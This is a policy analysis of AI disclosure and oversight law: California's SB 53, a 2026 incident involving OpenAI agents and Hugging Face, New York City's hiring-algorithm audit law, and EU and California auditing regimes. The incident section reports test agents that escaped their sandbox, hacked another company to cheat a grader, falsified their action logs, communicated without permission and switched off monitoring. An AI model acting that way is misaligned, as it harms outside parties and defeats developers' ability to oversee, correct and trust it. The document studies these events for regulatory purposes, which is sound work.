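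"Illusion" seems too strong, because California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government, including an engineer who believes that OpenAI violated SB 53. The serious gap concerns dangers that are legal. If a developer follows a framework with a reckless threshold, an engineer outside the safety team has nothing unlawful to report, and SB 53's protection for reporting a danger does not cover that engineer.

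The Act's list of recipients also leaves out reporters and watchdog groups. An OpenAI employee who knew that the Midas Project was right could safely tell the Attorney General, but SB 53 would not protect them for giving the evidence to the Midas Project. The state would then have to recognise the report's importance without help from the outsiders who had been studying the promise.

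## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the limits of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the models to attack another company, and they seem to have done it to cheat on the test.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but California officials decided that this incident did not qualify. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. An outside investigation followed, as did a series of admissions by rival companies and a lawsuit by the state.

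### Who learned what, and from whom

The facts came out over about four months:

- May: OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, according to Mission Local. It did not describe this publicly until August.
- 10–13 July: Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, whose security team detected and stopped them.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI's part in the attack was not yet public.
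- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) revealed that the agents ran on its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype.
- 28 July: OpenAI added that it had never intended to release the prototype, and that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services.
- 5 August: OpenAI staff told a security conference that agents had been exchanging messages without permission, some of them since May.
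- 26 August: OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a 91-page investigation, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- 16 November: California sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI had recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

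It is still unclear how OpenAI found out. In its July announcement, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity "internally". According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Both accounts could be true if the security team had noticed something odd without understanding it.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company also spoke to law enforcement and other government authorities. Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to tell Cal OES depends on the definition of a critical safety incident.

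### Applying the four categories

Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written in July within days of OpenAI's announcement, that the law arguably did not require a report. According to them, California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories are easy to rule out.

The first covers theft of model weights or tampering with them, and requires a death or injury. OpenAI's agents gained high-level access to some of its internal systems, but the attack injured nobody, so it would not have qualified even if they had reached the weights.

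The second covers actual catastrophes. An autonomous cyberattack could qualify only if it caused mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm from this incident as limited.

The third is loss of control, which OpenAI plainly suffered. But the definition requires that someone be hurt, so a model could break into a hundred companies without meeting it.

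The fourth category, a model's deception of its developer, requires no injury. It has three parts: the deception, the exclusion for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the increase in catastrophic risk. People can reasonably disagree about each of them.

Arnold and Llerena thought that the models' behavior might qualify as deception, but that the models might simply have used every available means to finish the task. Public accounts did not yet show whether the models had tried to hide anything. A month later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the METR and Redwood report, that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts examined. This makes the case for deception considerably stronger, but the falsifications they found were small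 tests, and the agents' written reasoning showed that these were meant to fool the program grading them. A court would have to decide whether tricking a grader counts as subverting OpenAI's "controls or monitoring".

According to KQED, SB 53's exclusion for evaluations expressly covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the statute's wording better. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, while the behaviour in question is deception of the developer. The test instructions also told each agent to use one particular weakness in its target and warned that any other method would fail.

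Arnold and Llerena consider the last part, increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking ability increases the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a break-in with limited losses is far less serious than mass casualties. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions models that attack computer systems without human oversight or evade their developer's control, and these models did both. OpenAI itself wrote that the incident showed that "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". An event that changes the developer's own view of what its models can do outside the laboratory arguably demonstrates increased risk.

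The reporting duty applies to incidents involving frontier models, and the Act only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller ones. The prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. Outsiders would need to know how much computing power OpenAI used to train it to determine whether the duty applied to it.

### How Cal OES read the law

Cal OES interpreted the reporting requirement narrowly. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a committee hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson added that lawmakers had not meant to require reports of every security breach at an AI company.

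That is a sensible principle. If a criminal stole passwords from an AI company's payroll department, two people at Cal OES would gain nothing by reading about it, and a flood of such reports could hide an important one. But the principle is a weak defence of excluding this event, which OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident". Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence of falsified records, which is the most relevant to the fourth category.

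Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, told the same hearing it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. She added, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." When the threshold is so high that an honest company may never have to report anything, the state cannot tell from a lack of reports whether a company is complying or hiding an incident.

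### A duty that depends on the missing facts

Under the fourth category, a developer has to report an event if its model deceived it and the event shows increased catastrophic risk. Establishing either condition requires an investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is supposed to produce this information, but the law requires the information before the duty to report begins.

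The deadline makes the problem worse. If OpenAI's 15 days had started on 21 July, it would have had to report by 5 August. METR and Redwood agreed the terms of their investigation on 29 July and published on 26 August, three weeks after that deadline. They revised their findings substantially after going back to OpenAI for more data. A developer acting in good faith might not know within 15 days whether its models had deceived it.

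SB 53 partly allows for this. According to the text of the Act published by Counsel Stack, a developer can amend its report when it learns more, so a cautious company could file early and correct the report later. But a company that would rather not report can use the same uncertainty as a reason not to file. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself, although Cal OES is not required to review such reports.

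Arnold and Llerena would make companies report a wider range of events but keep the basic report short. Companies would have to report surprising events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Either loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. This would also help an agency without specialists, because an ordinary official can establish that a model got out of its test environment and into another company's systems, but would struggle to say whether the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

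### What a report would have told the state

Even if the law had applied, Cal OES would not have learned much from the required report. OpenAI could probably have written it in one paragraph, since the law requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing the event, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

Arnold and Llerena list the questions outsiders were asking in July, including some from the researcher Stephen Casper. The table compares several of these questions with the contents of a report.

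| Question | Would the report have to answer it? | What has since come out |
|---|---|---|
| What had OpenAI told the models to do? | No | To attack test targets by one specified method |
| Did the models hide what they did? | Only if the developer gave this as a reason for reporting | Some falsified records, in small tests |
| Had OpenAI seen similar behaviour before? | No | Yes, from May |
| How did OpenAI find out, and how quickly? | No | The accounts are hard to reconcile |
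| Was the test environment secure enough? | No | The state alleges that it was not |
| What safeguards would apply when testing resumed? | No | OpenAI has described some, including stricter controls on its systems |

The report would also have been confidential, so Hugging Face, rival developers and the researchers who spent July analysing the attack could not have read it. Arnold and Llerena say those outside experts worked out much of what the event meant, and point out that most of them do not work for any government.

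### The outside investigation and its limits

The METR and Redwood investigation is the closest thing to expert review in this case. OpenAI let two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist work at its offices for six days over three visits. It gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had set up. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

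They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks they could not complete honestly and were looking for a way to cheat that would work on any task.

OpenAI first said that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did so mainly to learn how the grading program worked so that they could trick it, since many had already found a way to produce the right answers. A company that relied on OpenAI's first account might secure the solutions without preventing similar attacks.

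OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the activity in May and the agents' continuing access to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Nearly all the data came from the last week of the permitted period.

The parties also agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the models did and why. OpenAI requested the one about whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded questions about whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its security, and whether its own investigation and repairs were adequate. It also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

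OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except for a general description of the terms. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they mention, one of which concerns how it trained and used the prototype. They could not run the prototype themselves.

These terms allowed the experts to describe the models' conduct in detail but not to assess whether OpenAI had been careless, one of the questions a regulator would most need to answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

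The investigation also shows how much work expert review can involve. There was far too much material to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had lied. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free. By comparison, the governor's budget proposed $618,000 for all of Cal OES's AI duties for a year.

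Even so, the public learned far more from this investigation than it would have from a report under SB 53. The investigators took no payment, and because they published the limits on their work, readers can see which questions remain open. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for more access, so that outside experts can run the models involved and study their training data.

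### Other break-ins and OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping its test environment. KQED warned at the time that the other developers' silence did not mean their models had never escaped. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems. By September, Google had confirmed that its models had done so too, and *The Indian Express* reported that its Gemini model had hacked three companies. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

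OpenAI's example probably made these admissions easier. The first company to say that its models have hacked somebody attracts most of the attention, and a company that discloses later can present its case as part of an industry-wide problem. But voluntary disclosure left gaps. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not made public. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came out only because the Attorney General was investigating.

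On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after the governor signed it. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It defined these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but would not clearly cover one that stayed within OpenAI's own network, although OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal controls.

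The rules OpenAI requested would also impose costs on its competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, argued that large developers could absorb the expense more easily than new ones. Kimura accepted that the rules might still be necessary. OpenAI had itself warned Governor Newsom a year earlier about burdening smaller companies. California's later proposals go further than OpenAI's by requiring independent oversight.

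### The laws behind the state's lawsuit

State attorneys general began with what companies had chosen to publish. On 3 August, 15 of them, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its records. They wrote that the company might have broken state and federal law "based on facts already in the public record", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month.

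California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into OpenAI in early September. He already had some leverage over the company. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he had approved its restructuring the year before under an agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of its models. The investigation led to subpoenas and, on 16 November, a lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court.

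The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices, and the part of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but the state's opening argument instead alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions.

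Two of the state's allegations, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and that it made misleading statements about safety, resemble breaches of duties in SB 53. Suing under the older laws avoids the question of whether the attack was a critical safety incident. These laws also offer broader remedies than SB 53's fine of up to $1 million per violation. California wants the court to make OpenAI change how it works, pay civil penalties, and give up any profits from the practices in question, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). However, the state may have to prove that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, which is much more technical than showing that a company missed a reporting deadline.

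OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company over a problem that every major AI developer has found. It has a point, and the case could discourage candour. Boone notes that the complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Lawyers at other developers might well conclude that their companies should publish less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the other incidents, so saying nothing might not have kept it out of court.

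### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the attack

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because its duties could be triggered in several ways. That is plausible, since the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, and did not require anyone to get hurt. But the incident still had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as it could under SB 53's fourth category.

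The stronger claim concerns the annual outside audits of safety practices that SB 1047 would have required of large developers. An auditor might have asked about the activity in May without waiting for OpenAI's permission or accepting its choice of dates. Calvin argued that the bill would have let the state start setting up such audits, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Nobody can show that an audit would have prevented the attack, because an annual one could easily miss a problem that developed over a few weeks.

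Wiener was also running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

### Did publicity make up for the statute?

One could treat the episode as a failure of disclosure law. California had a statute for reporting serious AI incidents, but in the state's view it did not cover the first known case of unreleased models attacking another company. This is an example of what Shen and colleagues, writing about data laws, call a specification gap, because the statute covers injuries and deception when the important fact was that the models had escaped. More expertise at Cal OES would not have closed the gap, although a specialist might have argued harder for applying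 the fourth category.

The episode can also be seen as a success for publicity. Within about six weeks of Hugging Face's announcement, outside experts had published a detailed account of the attack, and two rival developers had admitted to similar incidents. OpenAI had also shut down the prototype and tightened controls on its research systems, which slowed its work. The Next Web reports that the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. SB 53 did not require any of these disclosures or safety measures.

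But the publicity depended on an unusual victim. Hugging Face had the skill to recognise an AI agent in its systems and was willing to say so publicly, which made it much harder for OpenAI to stay silent. When agents misbehaved inside OpenAI's own network in May, there was no such victim, and the public heard nothing for months. The attack was also more alarming than any document about it, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI was responding to disclosure and how much to discovering what its models could do.

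Publicity brought this attack to light, but it is an unreliable way to learn about others. The activity in May is the best argument for a wider reporting duty. A rule covering escapes without injury might have brought that activity to the state's attention two months before the attack. Cal OES would still have needed someone who could see why a short report about agents leaving each other messages mattered.

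From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send legislators an annual summary of incidents. Its first summary may leave out the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of 2026, because Cal OES decided that the attack did not meet the threshold. If the summary lists no incidents, legislators will not be able to tell whether the year was safe or whether developers, like Cal OES, read the definition narrowly.

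## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and an agency without technical staff

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. These employers must hire an independent auditor to test each tool for bias, then publish a summary of the results. Since then, the city has also had trouble telling what it means when a company publishes nothing.

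The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which mainly polices deceptive sales practices, enforces the law. It seemed not to need its own technical specialists because the law requires outside audits, which SB 53 does not. But few employers posted an audit, and the agency overlooked problems in the audits it read.

### Which tools the law covers

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an auditor has tested it within the past year, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The employer must also tell applicants in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as disability law, requires one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

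Under the agency's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, including by a person (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

Suppose a bank bases 40% of a hiring decision on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience. The law covers the software. If the bank cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises the interview's to 40%, the law no longer applies, although the same software still scores every applicant.

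Local Law 144 allows an employer to keep using a hiring tool after publishing audit results that show severe bias, though federal discrimination law still applies.

### How to calculate an impact ratio

The auditor has to work out a selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, which is the share of its applicants who advance to the next stage. The auditor then divides each group's rate by that of the most-selected group to get an "impact ratio", as DCWP (2023) explains in its final rule. Here is a made-up example:

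| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.75 |

Women advance at three-quarters of the rate of men, a ratio of 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate but does not prove illegal discrimination. If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

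The published summary must include the number of applicants in each category and the selection or scoring rates, according to the National Law Review. Officials can therefore check the division with a calculator. It is harder to judge whether the auditor used the right data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that an audit can leave out particular time periods if it discloses the omission.

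In the example, suppose 26 of 100 women advanced in the first half of the year and 34 of 100 in the second, while 40 of 100 men advanced in each. The women's ratio is 0.75 for the full year, but it would be 0.85, above the rule of thumb, in an audit of the second half alone. The employer may have had a good reason to leave out the earlier months, such as a change in the software, but an official would need some understanding of statistics and of the tool to tell whether the reason was good.

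### What 155 students found

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and only 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

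The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies, and they missed two audits that the researchers found by emailing the employers. An ordinary applicant would probably have missed them too.

These figures do not show that most employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use a hiring algorithm, or might use one that the law doesn't cover. It might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private because it disliked the result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

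Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but checking would have required knowing how much weight their recruiters gave to a score, and that information is not on any website. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law.

A job applicant can't treat an employer's silence as bad news, the way buyers treat a seller's silence in Grossman and Milgrom's models, because an employer that publishes nothing may not use an algorithm. An employer with a poor result can therefore withhold it and look the same as the many that have nothing to publish.

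There is some evidence that employers do this. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Hiring tools might be that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors have a commercial interest in saying that tools need auditing, so their claims aren't enough evidence alone. However, Wright and colleagues found an employer that had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply when they asked about the removal.

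The fines give employers little reason to publish bad news. At $1,500 a day, one violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A federal discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.75 would give the plaintiff evidence to start with. A cautious lawyer might well advise the employer to risk the fine, particularly if the city seemed unlikely to notice the violation.

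### Where the agency looked for violations

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The agency mostly waited for complaints. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it also reviewed 32 companies, but took their names from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union publications that identified companies with published audits. The review therefore covered companies that had at least tried to comply, and would have missed any company that used a covered tool and published nothing.

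Even in this group, the agency found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They are only potential violations, and the agency has not agreed to investigate them all. But the gap is so wide that differences of opinion probably don't explain all of it.

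The agency had a formal procedure for these reviews, called the Enforcement Workbook, and could consult people with relevant knowledge at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. DLA Piper reports that it neither followed the workbook nor consulted the office when deciding whether the companies had violated the law. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, describe the office's resources as "largely unused". Officials who cannot see what is wrong with an audit may not realise that it needs a second opinion.

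### Complaints from people who do not know

The agency received only two complaints about automated hiring tools during the period that the Comptroller reviewed, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). Other complaints may not have reached it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the agency. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The agency's website also did not clearly explain how to file a complaint about a hiring tool.

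The city could fix the helpline with better instructions and some training. The more serious problem is that rejected applicants rarely know an algorithm judged them. A customer can find a hidden fee on a receipt, but an applicant usually gets a polite email or no reply. The notice is supposed to tell applicants about the algorithm, but an employer that illegally fails to send one also keeps them from learning they have grounds to complain. Complaints are therefore least likely to expose the employers that ignore the law completely.

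Applicants who do learn about the tool still can't tell whether the employer gave its score more weight than the interview. They have little to gain by finding out, because the law gives them no right to sue, and a complaint won't get them the job.

The agency may have thought it had to wait for complaints. Wright and colleagues state that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office found that the agency could look for violations itself and rarely did. The Comptroller's staff tried to find violations by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that made or used hiring tools.

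### What the city has done since

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point is weak because two complaints and a review of companies that had already published audits could not have produced such evidence.

The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

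That may change under new leadership. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the agency in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

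It is unclear how much of this new capacity will go to Local Law 144. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the new division has already helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, and that its leader plans to use data analysis to strengthen wage and hour enforcement. Wage cases suit analysts because employers keep pay records, but the city has no register of employers that use hiring algorithms and no central collection of their audits.

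New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how algorithmic tools affect employees. A separate bill, which Hoodline reported in May, would create a city AI office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. The portal would keep complaints from getting lost, but applicants would still need to know they had something to report.

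### How much expert staff would have fixed

Experts would have helped most with the published audits, where they would probably have caught many of the problems the agency missed, especially those involving data and methods. But officials could have found some of these problems just by reading carefully. An official does not need training in machine learning to see that a summary is missing from a website, or to ask whether an auditor has a financial tie to the employer. If the agency had used the workbook, it might have caught much of what it missed without hiring anyone.

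Expert review of the posted audits would also have covered very few employers. Of the 267 employers in the Cornell sample with jobs in New York City, only 14, about 5%, had posted one. Nobody knows how many of the other 253 were required to have an audit.

Even for those 14, the experts would have had no firm standard to apply. While the agency was drafting its rules, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, complained that the law defined the ratio but not what makes an audit adequate. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the final rules still leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from software companies, which the law does not regulate, so the auditor often cannot inspect the underlying model or its training data, and the city's own expert would have had the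 same problem.

The agency's reliance on complaints was a separate failure. Technical staff could have reduced that reliance by tracing which employers use which tools, but only if their managers had wanted them to. An investigator with no technical background could have done much of this work by asking large employers what software they use.

Technical expertise would have helped least with the employer's discretion over whether the law applies. An expert could watch a demonstration, interview recruiters and catch an employer that had misdescribed its process. But if the bank in the earlier example really has cut the score's weight to 30%, it is exempt, and the expert can only confirm this. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it, which would remove most of the discretion. An official without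 technical expertise could apply that test by looking at the product.

This discretion can be defended, because an employer that gives an algorithm less influence to escape the law may be doing roughly what legislators hoped for. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. This effect does not depend on an expert regulator, but it may not make hiring fairer, since employers don't have to publish impact ratios for the human recruiters who replace the software.

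A cheaper reform would be to require every large employer in the city to declare whether it uses a hiring algorithm and, if it claims to be exempt, to explain why. Failing to file a declaration would then be a violation that anyone could spot, and an employee could expose a false one. California could similarly require any large AI developer that reports no critical safety incidents in a year to certify that it had none. If the annual summary from Cal OES then listed no incidents, it would at least be based on signed statements.

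## Adding expert readers in the European Union, California and New York

New York City's hiring law relied on outside auditors, but the city agency judged their work poorly. Governments overseeing frontier AI are now looking for more competent readers. The European Union sends developers' documents to an office with technical staff, New York State is creating an office that developers will pay for, and California has started to build a profession of private verifiers. Expert readers will achieve little without access to the developer's evidence and some power to act on what they find, and the three governments differ greatly on both.

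### What developers send the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove in another way that it does.

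The safety chapter requires signatories to send three kinds of document to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models:

- **Safety frameworks.** The office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the developer confirming a new or updated framework. Each update needs a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.
- **Model reports.** These are due by the time a model goes on the market. If a developer is acting in good faith, it can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.
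- **Serious incident reports.** The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

A model report contains much more than California's transparency report. The developer has to explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from its evaluations. A specialist can use the samples to see whether a test was hard enough, which a summary score would not show. Under the Code, developers are also expected to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

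The Code's incident rules are also broader than SB 53's. They cover a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody gets hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would have come much closer to being reportable under them. OpenAI might still have argued that the rules did not apply to its prototype, which it never intended to release.

The public sees far less than the office does. Developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive information. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets.

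### Whether the AI Office makes a difference

The Act gave the Commission its enforcement powers over these models from 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. In the earlier example, a developer saved $20 million by skipping proper monitoring and had a one-in-four chance of getting caught. If it faced this maximum fine, its expected cost would be $150 million, so it would do better to keep its promise.

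The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, compared with the two positions proposed for Cal OES. That total included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also promotes AI in Europe, so the number of staff who can judge a test for biological weapons risk is much smaller. The Act lets the office draw on a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert it to a risk it has missed.

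There is little public sign that the office's review has made safety frameworks more specific. The Act's duties for new models began in August 2025, but xAI and Microsoft weakened specific promises in 2026. The revisions Zhu traced that year were no more candid by the strict measure than the earlier ones.

This evidence is weak because most of these revisions came before the office could fine anyone. The office may also have obtained better answers in private. Outsiders can't compare the unredacted documents with the published ones, so they can't tell whether the office is demanding or passive.

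### An older test: the Digital Services Act

The EU had already combined risk reports, expert officials and outside auditors in its Digital Services Act. Since 2023, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have had to assess each year how their services might contribute to harms such as election interference. They must also pay for an independent audit, publish versions of the risk assessment and the audit report, and give researchers access to data.

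The first reports and audits came out in late 2024. Some auditors found breaches, even though the companies they audited were paying them. Civil society groups complained that the risk reports described the platforms' policies at length but gave little data on whether the policies worked. Readers of AI safety frameworks have much the same complaint.

The Commission's first fine under the Act, in December 2025, was €120 million against X for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers' access to public data. None of these findings required officials to decide whether a risk assessment was sound. Even a well-staffed regulator may start with the breaches that are easiest to prove.

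Researchers' right to data is the part of the EU's Digital Services Act most worth copying, because it lets outsiders check a company's claims without its permission. California's SB 53 contains no such right. But the right can take a long time to set up. The EU's detailed rules on access to platforms' non-public data took effect only in October 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms came under the Act.

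### What California has enacted

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, and neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 creates "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and can stay independent of the companies it assesses. It must also set out procedures for suspending auditors for failings such as misrepresentation or poor cybersecurity.

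The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes this as a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers have fairly little reason to volunteer. Under an earlier draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), judges would have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Under the final version, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Dropping this presumption was probably wise, since a lenient verifier could have shielded a careless developer, but it removed the main incentive to take part.

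The state may not learn much from the verifiers either. Each must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but it does not have to report its findings. A complete report could therefore omit a verifier's conclusion that a model was dangerous.

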